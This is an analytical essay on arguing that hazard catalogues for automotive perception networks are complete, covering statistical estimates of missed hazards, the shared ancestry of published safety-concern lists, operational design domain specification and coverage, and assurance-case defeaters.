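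The formula estimates the size of the pool from which both teams draw. That pool is the reference set U of a completeness claim only if every hazard in U has a fair chance of getting onto either list. Software inspections rarely meet this condition either, because nearly all reviewers notice a misspelt name but miss a requirement that nobody wrote down.

The estimate can be too low even if the teams share no reading list. Suppose 20 of the 60 concerns are so well known that any team has a 90% chance of listing each one, while the other 40 are obscure and have a 10% chance each. Two teams working independently will each list 22 concerns on average, 18 well-known and 4 obscure. On average, between 16 and 17 concerns will appear on both lists, nearly all of them well-known. The estimate is then about 29, less than half the true number.

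The formula can also overestimate the number of missing hazards. If two teams agree in advance that one will examine the data and the other the network, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be huge. Underestimation is worse for a safety case because it gives false reassurance, and it is also more likely among people who attend the same workshops.

### More than two lists

With more lists, engineers can use an estimator that the statistician Anne Chao developed in the 1980s and that ecologists use to count species. It relies on the rarest finds. Let k be the number of lists, f₁ the number of entries that appear on exactly one of them and f₂ the number that appear on exactly two. The estimated number of entries on no list, f₀, is

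f₀ ≥ ((k − 1) / k) × f₁² / (2 × f₂).

The idea is that hazards listed in only one catalogue resemble those missing from all of them. If nearly every hazard appears in several catalogues, few are likely to have been missed altogether. But if many appear in only one, further catalogues would probably have added many more.

The sign ≥ is there because the formula gives a minimum. Suppose that each list includes a given concern with probability p, which may differ from concern to concern. Summing over all concerns, the expected values are

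- f₀ = Σ (1 − p)ᵏ
- f₁ = k × Σ p(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹
- f₂ = (k(k − 1) / 2) × Σ p²(1 − p)ᵏ⁻².

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the square of the sum in the second line is at most the product of the other two sums. Solving for f₀ gives Chao's formula. The derivation does not assume that all concerns are equally easy to find, the assumption that made the estimate from two lists unreliable.

The gain can be large. If five teams independently list concerns from among the 20 well-known and 40 obscure ones, they will on average find about 36, with 13 on only one list and 3 on exactly two. The formula gives (4 / 5) × 13² / (2 × 3), or about 22 missing, for a total of just under 59. We could therefore tell from five mediocre lists that they had missed about 40% of the concerns. A case for saturation based on five such lists and a low Chao estimate would deserve a good deal of respect.

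The formula assumes that the lists are independent. Suppose that the first team lists 22 of the 60 concerns, and the other four teams read that list, keep all of it and add four concerns between them. Two of the additions stay on one list each, and the other two are each copied onto a second list. Then f₁ and f₂ are both 2, and the formula estimates that 0.8 of a concern is missing, when 34 are. The estimate is too low because copying makes entries common that would otherwise have been rare, and the formula gives a low estimate when few entries are rare.

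### Who built on whom

The published catalogues appear to be independent, as this argument requires. In early 2020, a team at Bosch published a list of nine safety concerns, and a team from the supplier Valeo and the car maker Volkswagen published a list of five insufficiencies. A third list appeared later that year, Siemens and the Technical University of Munich published one in 2023, and Bosch published another in 2024. All five lists include some version of both brittleness and incomprehensibility.

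The acknowledgements suggest that the two papers are not fully independent. Willers and colleagues, the Bosch team of 2020, received part of their funding from the German research project KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") and thank Peter Schlicht of Volkswagen for reviewing their work. Schlicht co-wrote *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* with Timo Sämann and Fabian Hüger. The three had funding from the same project and thank two of the Bosch team, Sebastian Sudholt and Stephanie Abrecht, for discussions. According to the Lamarr Institute's *The path to secure AI*, the project had 24 partners from industry and research and was led by Volkswagen and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS.

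The third list of 2020 belongs to the same project. In *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020) cite both earlier lists and identify four insufficiencies: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. Their team includes Sämann and Shervin Raafatnia, who was on the first Bosch team, and their acknowledgements thank Willers, Schlicht and Hüger, so the three lists are not independent.

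*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Siemens and in Munich, is meant for AI systems of every kind. It lists 24 "AI hazards" compiled from the literature, with the sources of each. Eight entries cite Willers and colleagues, and seven cite *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) whose contributors also include Sämann and Schwalbe. Four entries cite both, so 11 of the 24 draw at least partly on work by people who wrote the earlier lists. The remaining 13 cite other works, including technical standards and research on fairness, documentation and attacks on training data. The Siemens list is therefore the most independent of the later ones, though only partly independent.

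The 2024 catalogue by Abrecht and colleagues is an open revision of the 2020 Bosch list. Two of its four authors, Abrecht and Raafatnia, had worked on the original, and a third, Matthias Woehrle, contributed to the survey that Siemens used. Agreement with official standards is not clearly independent support either, because Abrecht and colleagues write that the concept of safety concerns had already inspired ISO PAS 8800, a standard on AI in road vehicles that was then forthcoming.

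Later users add to the impression of consensus without adding evidence. Schwalbe's slides, *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (2023), list twelve concerns. Nine correspond to the Bosch list of 2020, two (plausibility and efficiency) correspond to the Valeo and Volkswagen list, and the last is inadequate specification of the ODD. An engineer who saw these slides without their references could easily take them for independent confirmation of both lists. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares the properties in two standards, judges those in ISO PAS 8800 too broad for perception in automated vehicles, and adopts the five insufficiencies of 2020. That choice is sensible, but it isn't independent evidence for the five.

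Researchers ought to read earlier work, because a compiler who ignored it to preserve independence would produce a worse list. But a team that improves an existing list can't also provide an independent check on it. If the second list keeps everything on the first, m equals n₁ and the Lincoln-Petersen formula returns n₂, the length of the second list, whatever is on it. Abrecht and colleagues map all nine of the original concerns onto their own fourteen, so for these two lists the formula estimates a total of exactly 14 concerns, with none missing.

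### Deciding what counts as a match

To count matches between catalogues, someone must first decide which entries describe the same hazard. This is easy with fish, because each fish is either marked or not. It is harder with hazard lists, because they use different words and levels of detail. One list also sometimes names missing properties where another names the sources behind them, as Abrecht and colleagues say of the five insufficiencies.

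| What goes wrong | Willers and colleagues | Sämann and colleagues | Schwalbe and colleagues (2020) | Schnitzer and colleagues (2023) | Abrecht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small input changes upset the output | Brittleness | Lack of robustness | Instability | Lack of robustness | Brittleness |
| Nobody can follow how the network reaches an output | Incomprehensible behaviour | Lack of explainability | Black-box nature | Lack of explainability | Incomprehensibility |
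| Confidence scores mislead | Unreliable confidence information | Part of lack of plausibility | – | Uncertainty concerns | Uncertainty quantification challenges |
| The input changes over the years | Distributional shift over time | Part of lack of generalisation | – | Data drift | Distributional shift over time |
| Training labels are wrong | Dependence on labelling quality | – | – | Incorrect data labels | Insufficient labelling quality |
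| The network needs too much time or hardware | – | Lack of efficiency | – | Missing requirements for the hardware | Part of safety-agnostic evaluation |
| Outputs break physical laws | – | Lack of plausibility | – | – | – |

The matches in the first two rows are straightforward. Those further down depend on what the reader counts as a match. Sämann and colleagues illustrate lack of generalisation with new car brands, Asian cities and a different camera lens. Abrecht and colleagues would divide these examples among at least two concerns, distributional shift over time and domain mismatch. One entry on the first list then corresponds to several on the second, so the number of matches depends on which list the reader counts from, but the formula takes only one value of m. The two remaining entries by Schwalbe and colleagues, simple performance issues and incorrect internal logic, are so broad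 that a reader could match them to almost anything in the lower rows or to nothing.

These decisions control the result. Compare the five insufficiencies with the fourteen concerns of 2024:

| Rule for matching | Matches | Estimated total | Distinct entries found | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only near-synonyms (robustness, explainability) | 2 | 35 | 17 | 18 |
| Also confidence scores, for plausibility | 3 | 23 | 16 | 7 |
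| Any entry under which the other could fall | 5 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The same two lists thus support both the conclusion that more than half of all concerns are missing and the conclusion that none are. Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from comparing different links in the causal chain. Sämann and colleagues discuss causes as "acquired reasons", such as the specification of the data set, the design of the network and the training process. Comparing these reasons with the Bosch lists would show more overlap. To get a meaningful estimate, the teams would have to agree on the link in the chain, the level of detail and the rule for matching before they saw each other's entries.

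The 2024 Bosch list and the 2023 Siemens list make a better pair because both concentrate on sources. They have 14 and 24 entries, like the lists in the invented example. On a generous reading, 13 of the 14 Bosch concerns match an entry on the Siemens list, all except the misalignment of intention, specification and implementation. The estimated total is then 14 × 24 / 13, or just under 26. The lists contain 25 distinct entries between them, so less than one concern appears to be missing.

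But of the 13 Siemens entries with a Bosch partner, 10 cite either the first Bosch list or the survey to which Abrecht and Woehrle contributed. Of the 11 without a partner, only concept drift does, and it closely resembles an entry that has a partner. The three matches without such a citation are also the loosest. They pair data biases in general with discrimination against groups of people, domain mismatch with problems of synthetic data, and safety-agnostic evaluation with poor planning of performance requirements. So the lists clearly agree almost only on concerns that both took from the same place, and most of the entries that the Siemens team drew from other sources have no Bosch partner.

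Some of those other things lie outside the Bosch team's subject. Harm to users' privacy, for instance, belongs on a list for all AI systems but does not cause a car to miss a pedestrian. A capture-recapture estimate assumes that the teams sampled the same population, but these teams sampled two that only partly overlap. Data poisoning, however, does fall within the Bosch team's subject, because an attacker who slips malicious examples into the training set could make a pedestrian detector fail. The fourteen concerns include no separate entry for it. A defender of the Bosch list could file it under labelling quality or brittleness, but whether the list had missed a hazard would then depend, again, on the choice of matching rule.

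Even with their shared ancestry, the lists fail the test that interviewers use. Abrecht and colleagues classify two of their concerns as wholly new compared with the nine of 2020, which is 22% new information against the test's threshold of 5%. Schnitzer and colleagues called their 2023 list preliminary and expected further use cases to reveal more pitfalls.

### Lists written by language models

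A safety team that cannot find five independent groups of experts might instead ask five language models. A model can produce a list of hazards in under a minute, as often as asked. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* and *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* use models at different points in the search, and each raises a different question about independence.

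In the first, the model works within an existing STPA analysis, so its entries will lack any variable the analysts left out. Using the model this way is closer to adding another analyst to the same analysis than to producing a second catalogue.

Generating scenarios more freely removes that constraint, but the resulting lists may still share sources. Developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where the Bosch list and the Valeo and Volkswagen list have been freely available since early 2020. A model that lists brittleness, poor labels and distributional shift when asked about perception networks may be reproducing those lists. Using models from several companies helps less than using several human teams would, because the companies' training texts overlap heavily. Models also do not normally give a reliable source for each entry, as Schnitzer and colleagues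 did, so nobody can repeat the check that revealed the shared sources of the Siemens and Bosch lists.

Repeating the request does not solve this. An engineer could run one model 100 times, treat each answer as a list and calculate Chao's estimate from the entries that appear once or twice. The result would be a sound estimate only of how many different entries the model would eventually produce in response to that request. A low number of missing entries would mean that the engineer had already collected nearly all of them.

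A fairer test uses hazards that the engineers know about but that cannot have been in the model's training data. Software testers do something similar when they plant defects in a program and count how many their colleagues find. Suppose a vehicle maker has an unpublished record of 40 distinct causes of perception failures from its test fleet. A model's list covers 12 of them and a human team's list covers 15. If the two lists were independent, they would have about 12 × 15 / 40 = 4.5 causes in common. If they have 11 in common instead, the model and the team are largely finding the same causes, and the Lincoln-Petersen formula would have estimated a total of about 16 when the maker knows of 40. The same test works for two human teams. It measures dependence only on failures that have already happened, and the lists' omissions may be more or less alike for failures that have not happened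 yet.

A model's agreement with existing catalogues should therefore count for less than its disagreement. Ten models repeating the fourteen Bosch concerns would add almost nothing to the case that the fourteen are complete. But if even one model proposes a valid concern missing from every catalogue, the catalogues had not reached saturation, whatever the model was trained on.

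## Complete for a defined operating domain

HAZOP grids and agreeing catalogues are both attempts to list what can go wrong with a perception system in any setting, but each system runs only in some settings. A hazard list for a driverless shuttle that never leaves a fenced depot does not need to cover tunnels, level crossings or oncoming lorries. The shuttle's developers can therefore make the smaller claim that their catalogue is complete for the conditions in which they allow it to run.

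Safety engineers have long limited their claims to defined conditions. Koopman and Widen cite a British defence standard under which a safety case covers "a given application in a given operating environment". An airliner that could not survive a hurricane is still safe if pilots keep it out of hurricanes. Limiting the domain is even more attractive for learned perception, because the variety of the open world makes the list of hazards endless. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, argue that engineers can replace an infinite range of real conditions with a defined set of parameters, evaluate those systematically and avoid much physical testing. They add that this often means leaving out increasingly unlikely situations once the chance that an omitted one poses an unreasonable risk is low enough, which is a statistical judgement.

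### From attributes to a closed world

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, shows how to write a domain down. An attribute is something like road type or the presence of pedestrians, and each attribute has a set of possible values. If Xᵢ is the set of values for attribute i, the operational domain contains every combination of values:

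OD = X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ.

A specification consists of statements that compare an attribute with a value, joined by "and" and "not". The ODD is the part of OD for which the specification is true. Shakeri's example is a system for motorways where pedestrians are prohibited, at speeds of up to 60 km/h:

Spec = (road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h).

The same notation can express limits that depend on one another. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only at 40 mph in rain. This rule becomes ¬(speed > 70 mph) ∧ ¬(rain = true ∧ speed > 40 mph).

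Small differences in wording can change what developers must show. Shakeri's sentence describes motorways where pedestrians are *prohibited*, but the formula requires that none be *present*. If a driver climbs out of a broken-down car, an automated vehicle nearby is still in the domain that the sentence describes, but it has left the one that the formula describes. The developers must show that the vehicle drives safely near the stranded driver if they use the sentence, or that it detects the driver and stops if they use the formula.

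Engineers usually take ODD attributes from a published taxonomy. Khastgir's, written for the British standards body BSI, divides them into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. It informed the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which specifies a taxonomy and a format for ODD definitions. With OpenODD, ASAM (2025), a standards association for the car industry, added a data model that lets software read the rules for including and excluding conditions. Such software can enforce limits and required choices. For example, Skoglund and colleagues' template accepts lane widths only between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and requires the user to choose between left-hand and right-hand traffic.

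An operating domain is not fully bounded until someone decides how to treat whatever its specification does not mention. Skoglund and colleagues use a restrictive rule, under which only listed elements belong to the domain. Shakeri describes a permissive one. For example, if the specification does not mention road types, the system may use all of them. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) combines the two approaches for farm machinery. Its rule excludes attributes that the specification does not mention, but includes all sub-attributes of a mentioned attribute unless the specification restricts them.

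Under the permissive rule, an electric scooter that no developer foresaw is inside the domain, so the catalogue must cover it, and the range of things to cover is as open-ended as before. Under the mixed rule, the scooter is inside if the specification mentions road users in general. Only the restrictive rule excludes it for certain, and then the developers have to show that the vehicle recognises the scooter as outside its domain. The vehicle will not recognise this if its detector classifies the rider as a pedestrian and the domain is a city where pedestrians are allowed.

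A closed world can also contain more conditions than anyone could list because, as Shakeri points out, a finite set of statements can define an infinite set of conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios set out in the design, since nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation.

### What a narrower domain saves

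Restricting the operating domain can still greatly reduce the number of combinations to test. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) studies a car that parks itself. It divides vehicle lighting into 2 bands, ambient light into 5, rain into 3, fog into 5, snow into 3 and speed into 3, for a total of 2 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 combinations. If the operator allows only the lowest speed band, the lightest snow band, the two lighter rain bands and the three fog bands with the best visibility, 2 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 60 combinations remain. A team could test all 60, including the interactions between conditions that a HAZOP tends to miss.

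Narrowing the operating domain shortens the list of triggering conditions, but it hardly changes the list of underlying concerns, because wrong labels and brittleness can make a network fail in a depot as well as on a motorway. A narrow domain does make each concern easier to investigate.

Developers also have to decide where to set the limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start with fixed bands. When simulated runs show that the car fails within limits that had seemed safe, an algorithm learns new limits from those runs. Some of the results are strange, such as a published rule that, under certain light and fog conditions, excludes all speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another admits speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is not too much rain. Limits learned from a finite set of runs may reflect chance features of those runs, so engineers have to review the limits before relying on them.

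### Leaving the domain

A driverless vehicle has no human operator to keep it out of dangerous conditions, as a pilot keeps an aircraft out of a hurricane. Koopman and Widen therefore consider it inadequate to define safety only for certain conditions unless the definition also covers enforcing that limit. The vehicle should not start a journey outside its ODD, and it needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it out. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls such exits inevitable in an open context. Its safety argument for driverless trucks travelling between freight hubs requires developers to show that the truck classifies the relevant conditions correctly, that it determines from them that it has left its ODD, and that this triggers a manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition, normally a stable stop.

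Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the conditions the sensors measure satisfy the specification. Let x be the true conditions and m the measured ones. The monitor misses an exit from the ODD whenever Spec(m) is true and Spec(x) is false, so its reliability depends on how well the vehicle measures each attribute. Some attributes are easy to measure without the camera network, such as the time of day from a clock and the type of road from a map.

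A limit that excludes pedestrians is harder to check, because the vehicle must detect a pedestrian to know that it has met one, and the restriction was supposed to make pedestrian detection unnecessary. The task is somewhat easier than in a city, since the vehicle only has to stop and need not predict where the person will walk. But the developers still need a hazard catalogue for the detector. Narrowing a domain therefore saves the most work when a simple, independent instrument can check the limit.

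Stopping can be dangerous too. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. Koopman and Widen explain that a vehicle that immobilises itself to avoid a crash in a situation it cannot handle may block an ambulance or a fire engine. Vehicles that share one ODD can also all leave it at the same time. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding that people attributed to a concert overloading the mobile phone network, although the concert was not on the street where the vehicles stopped.

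Developers have looked for alternatives to stopping the vehicle. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme by Colwell and others in which software recalculates the permitted domain as parts of the vehicle degrade. A car with a failed headlight, for instance, might keep driving until dusk. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), monitors can also detect that a limit is approaching and reduce the vehicle's functions before its performance becomes unsafe. Such monitoring works when conditions change gradually, as when fog gathers, but not when a pedestrian suddenly steps out from behind a parked lorry.

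### Full coverage of German motorways

If the domain is a finite set of described conditions, developers can measure how much of it their data cover. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp did this in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), using drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories, such as another vehicle cutting in. They also used 18 tags for details, such as whether a truck was nearby or a vehicle in the next lane was braking.

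Their main measure asks whether the data contain at least n examples of every pairing of tag and category. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, then

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × 18 × 10),

where the sum runs over all 180 pairings. At n = 10, coverage is 100%. It stays there up to n = 12, because the rarest pairing occurs 12 times: the vehicle changes lane in front of another while some nearby vehicle moves to the right.

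This result describes the data, and a developer could use it to see where more recordings were needed. But the tags cover only the types, positions, speeds and movements of vehicles, not rain, darkness or the road surface, so the score would be the same if every recording came from one sunny week. De Gelder and colleagues expect a real application to need more tags and categories.

De Gelder and colleagues also checked whether the 10 categories account for everything in the recordings. About 25% of the time, none of the listed scenarios was taking place, either because no other vehicle was nearby or because no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise coverage to 100%. They warn that two crude categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also achieve full coverage. Those two would be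 no more useful to an engineer than the catalogue entry "other sources of wrong output".

De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage, which concerns the aspects of the ODD that somebody has named, from completeness, which concerns whether the data contain all the relevant details. Coverage could still be 100% if the recordings left out the paths of some vehicles. They leave for future research how to measure completeness and how well an ODD matches the conditions a vehicle meets in service.

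### One set of test drives, six coverage figures

In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) show how much a coverage figure depends on how finely scenarios are divided. They arrange the features of a drive in a tree, so that overtaking, for example, can occur only on a road with several lanes. A logical formula determines whether each feature is present, and every permitted combination of features is a scenario class. A left turn at a junction with three yes-or-no features gives 2³ = 8 classes, so a single recorded drive covers one class, or 12.5% of them.

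For the experiment, they ran a driving simulator 100 times for five minutes each, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians and a random map, time of day and weather. Treating each vehicle in turn as the automated one gave 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 segments. They then counted classes using the whole tree and five selections from it.

| Features that define the classes | Classes observed |
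|---|---|
| Driving in relation to roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Environmental conditions and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in each environmental condition | over 90% |
| Driving in relation to other road users | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

Every row uses the same drives. With roads, lanes and signs alone, 12,233 segments were enough to fill every class. With the full tree, 3,702 classes were still empty after all 113,767 segments, which implies about 5,000 classes in total. More simulation of the same type would fill the empty classes slowly. When Schallau and colleagues combined roads with other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three-quarters of all segments.

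The 26% figure may be too low, because the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of possible classes, and some of the empty ones may describe situations that cannot occur. Others are empty because of the maps. For example, heavy traffic never appeared at a yield sign because the only yield sign was on a small side road. In one respect the figure is too high, because the tree has no features for roadworks, which the simulator could not represent. If the tree gained a yes-or-no feature, such as "electric scooter present", that could combine with every class but never occurred in the drives, the number of classes would double and coverage of the same recordings would fall from 26% to 13%.

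A test set can cover every coarse class and still have gaps within those classes, just as a catalogue with a full set of headings can still miss hazards under them. A developer who reports 100% coverage therefore has to say which classes it refers to and why no finer distinction matters to safety. To show that no finer distinction matters, the developer needs to know which combinations make the network fail. The tree treats fog with a crossing pedestrian and fog with a bus lane as equally important, although the first may well cause a failure and the second may not.

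Automating the count does not remove this dependence. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to label driving scenes from data that the vehicle's perception system has already computed. The labels come from an American study of human drivers, which listed 95 types of conflict. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into an articulated bus because its software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half. The crash fits the list's rear-end category, but a developer could fill that category with hundreds of scenes without including an articulated bus.

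### Six conditions for a driverless train

The train study by Schnitzer and colleagues shows how a domain specification supports an actual safety argument. Their six conditions for the track detector come from the ODD, so the conditions depend on the ODD being properly defined. The team assumes that it already is, and refers to separate work for the argument that it is adequate. They acknowledge that an inadequate ODD is itself a safety concern.

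Real images of every condition are scarce, so engineers make the test data by altering ordinary ones, for instance by changing brightness and contrast to imitate different lighting. If Dᵢ is the data set for condition i and P is a measure of performance, such as the overlap between the marked track and the true track, the requirement is

P(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every i,

where the threshold vᵢ reflects how likely and how severe the condition is. The "for every i" is what makes the argument look complete, but it covers only the conditions on a list that the team hesitates to call complete.

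Their search for unknown conditions, which they call counterfactual analysis, is meant to show that the detector has no unknown weaknesses. The search is a sensible addition because it tests the list of six instead of trusting it. If it found a single new condition that degraded performance, the engineers would know that the list was incomplete and what to add.

The requirement attached to this goal is weaker than the goal. The engineers collect the examples that the search produces into a data set and check that performance on it reaches a threshold. This check gives little evidence about weaknesses that the search did not find. A less thorough search could even make the requirement easier to meet, since it would produce fewer difficult examples. Schnitzer and colleagues set no rule for how long or how widely to search. Without one, the claim that no unknown weaknesses exist has about as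 much support as the claim that a hazard list is complete because experts ran out of ideas.

### Missing attributes

The most serious objection to the domain argument is that a specification can leave out an attribute that matters. Shakeri notes that some standards may count the type of asphalt as relevant because it affects handling, while others may consider it too detailed. In the parking study, a program can find by comparing numbers that vehicle lighting above 150 lux belongs to no band and that a speed of exactly 60 km/h belongs to two, but it can't detect that an attribute such as reflections on a wet floor is missing.

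*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that developers mostly use machine learning because they cannot specify the operational domain well. If so, the domain argument relies on a specification that developers usually cannot write well. A defender of the domain argument can answer that specifying where a system works is easier than specifying what it must recognise. "Dry motorway in daylight" is a usable limit even if nobody can define a pedestrian's appearance in numbers.

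This answer is right to limit completeness to a defined domain, but many failures happen inside that domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the real world W, the operational design domain (ODD) C within it, and the model M of the ODD that developers create when they use AI. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C for a vehicle intended for Europe. M only approximates C, so it does not adequately cover some conditions in C, possibly including a rare but valid European sign. An ODD monitor would raise no alarm for such a sign, because the sign is within the specified domain.

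Developers need another type of monitor for that region, one that compares incoming data with the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that the two types of boundary do not always match. An unusual image can come from well inside the ODD, and an ordinary-looking one can come from outside it. Using both monitors is better than using either alone, but even together they cannot show that the specification has all the attributes it needs, especially for pixel-level variation, which no ODD describes.

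### Uncertain limits and a changing world

Uncertain boundaries are easier to handle, because engineers can add a margin. In the restricted version of the parking example, the domain ends where visibility falls below 244 metres. If the sensor can read up to 20% too high, the car should stop at any reading below 244 × 1.2, or about 293 metres. It will sometimes stop when it could have continued, which costs money but doesn't reduce safety, provided it stops somewhere harmless. This method requires a known error, so nobody can state a comparable margin for "no pedestrian present" without first establishing how often, and in what circumstances, the detector misses a pedestrian.

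A correct specification can also become wrong without anyone editing it. "City streets in daylight" described a different set of road users before electric scooters came into use. Khastgir requires that users be able to add new attributes to an ODD definition, and Skoglund and colleagues want each revision to include its reasons, its approvals and an analysis of its effect on safety. These practices keep the document up to date once somebody has noticed a change. Noticing it takes data from vehicles in service and people who look for road users missing from the specification, so anyone who claims completeness needs a plan for renewing that claim.

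Newer monitors may help a vehicle notice when it has left its ODD. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses vision-language models, which process images together with text, to recognise elements of an extended ISO 34503 taxonomy without special training for the task. A developer could add "electric scooter" to such a monitor by changing a few words instead of collecting thousands of labelled pictures. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance replace the yes-or-no check with a running estimate of how far to trust the object detector in the current light, weather and speed. Both methods make an ODD more useful during driving, but a vision-language model is itself a learned perception component and can miss a scooter for many of the reasons in the hazard catalogue.

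The best way to defend the domain argument is to control the place as well as describe it. The operator of a fenced depot can lock the gate, control the lighting, ban scooters and check each morning that the specification still holds. An unlisted object there breaks the rules, so staff can find and remove it, and the vehicle can stop without blocking an ambulance. On a motorway, the law keeps most pedestrians out, but a driver whose car has broken down may still be on foot. On a city street, the developer controls almost nothing except when and where the vehicle drives, so a claim to have listed every relevant condition depends on how well the specification describes what other people choose to do.

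## Complete enough because every known doubt has been answered

No grid, comparison of lists or domain specification can prove that a hazard catalogue for city streets omits nothing. Engineers can still have good reasons to believe it omits nothing important, just as a doctor can have good reasons for a diagnosis without ruling out every known disease. To justify that belief, they look for ways the catalogue could be incomplete and address each one they find.

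People who set out to show that something is safe tend to find that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in Afghanistan. Investigators found that the organisations involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and had treated its safety case as paperwork (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023, *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*). This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team whose task is to find omissions has much more reason to look for them.

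Such a team can also use the other three arguments, because the weaknesses of those arguments are doubts that somebody can state and investigate. For example, the model behind a grid may have no place for labelling errors, catalogues that agree may come from the same source, and a domain specification may leave out wet floors. A catalogue that withstands determined challenges on all these points deserves more trust than one that nobody has challenged.

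### The side-claim that nothing is missing

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking assurance cases that gives the completeness premise a fixed place in the argument. It allows only five types of step. One of them, the decomposition block, splits a parent claim into subclaims and adds a side-claim that the split is a proper one. If ⊃ stands for "implies", the block has the form

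side-claim ∧ subclaim₁ ∧ … ∧ subclaimₙ ⊃ parent claim.

For a pedestrian detector, the parent claim might be that no safety concern makes the detector unacceptably dangerous. Each subclaim would deal with one concern, such as brittleness, and the side-claim would be that the list of concerns leaves none out.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, require the side-claim of a split into hazards to cover combinations of hazards as well as single ones. That standard is hard to meet for a track detector whose makers have tested droplets and dusk separately. But they suggest less demanding evidence for the side-claim, namely a record that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Such a record shows that the team worked as good teams do, but teams that worked through every cell of a grid have still missed hazards.

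In an earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) write that nobody can know that all hazards have been identified. Splitting the argument for a system's safety into hazards can therefore show only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe", which is weaker than showing that the system is safe in all circumstances.

### A light that works today

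A critic can challenge any part of an assurance case by attaching a defeater, which is a stated reason to doubt that part. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who has installed a light and wants to show that it is OK. The electrician splits this claim into three cases (the bulb is OK, the switch is OK and the wiring is OK) and adds the side-claim that there are no other cases to consider. A critic objects that the three cases are not enough, because a light that works today may soon fail.

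The critic is right if the bulb, the switch or the wiring is likely to fail soon. The electrician can show that the bulb is unlikely to, because it is a long-lasting LED, but has not investigated the other two. In Assurance 2.0 every claim is true, false or unsupported, and an unresolved defeater makes the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim above it. The electrician therefore has to extend the case to cover the future.

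The omission the critic found concerned time, the t in U(S, D, t), rather than a component. Bulb, switch and wiring may be all the parts that matter, and the electrician could have inspected all three at length without noticing the omission.

A defeater can end in three ways. Take the doubt that the fourteen concerns of Abrecht and colleagues have no separate entry for data poisoning:

- **Refuted.** The developers show that the doubt is mistaken, perhaps because their own staff recorded and labelled every image on a closed network. The original case stands.
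- **Sustained.** The developers find that outsiders could have altered the data. They must change the argument, the system or both, for example by adding an entry for poisoning and checking the data for it.
- **Accepted as a residual risk.** The doubt is justified, but the developers judge the risk small enough to accept and record their reasons.

While a sustained defeater remains, the parent claim is unsupported but not necessarily false, so a gap in the argument does not show that the detector is dangerous.

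Bloomfield and Rushby sort the doubts that developers might accept into three grades. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold of concern, so the developers must remove or reduce it. Minor doubts each fall below the threshold but could exceed it together, so 10 might be acceptable and 100 might not. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even together. Experts set the threshold using their best judgement.

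Developers could easily accept too many minor doubts about a perception system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the reasons for a self-driving car to misread a scene may each apply very rarely but together make its vision system fail quite often. Developers can count the doubts they have accepted, but the total risk also depends on reasons that nobody has thought of.

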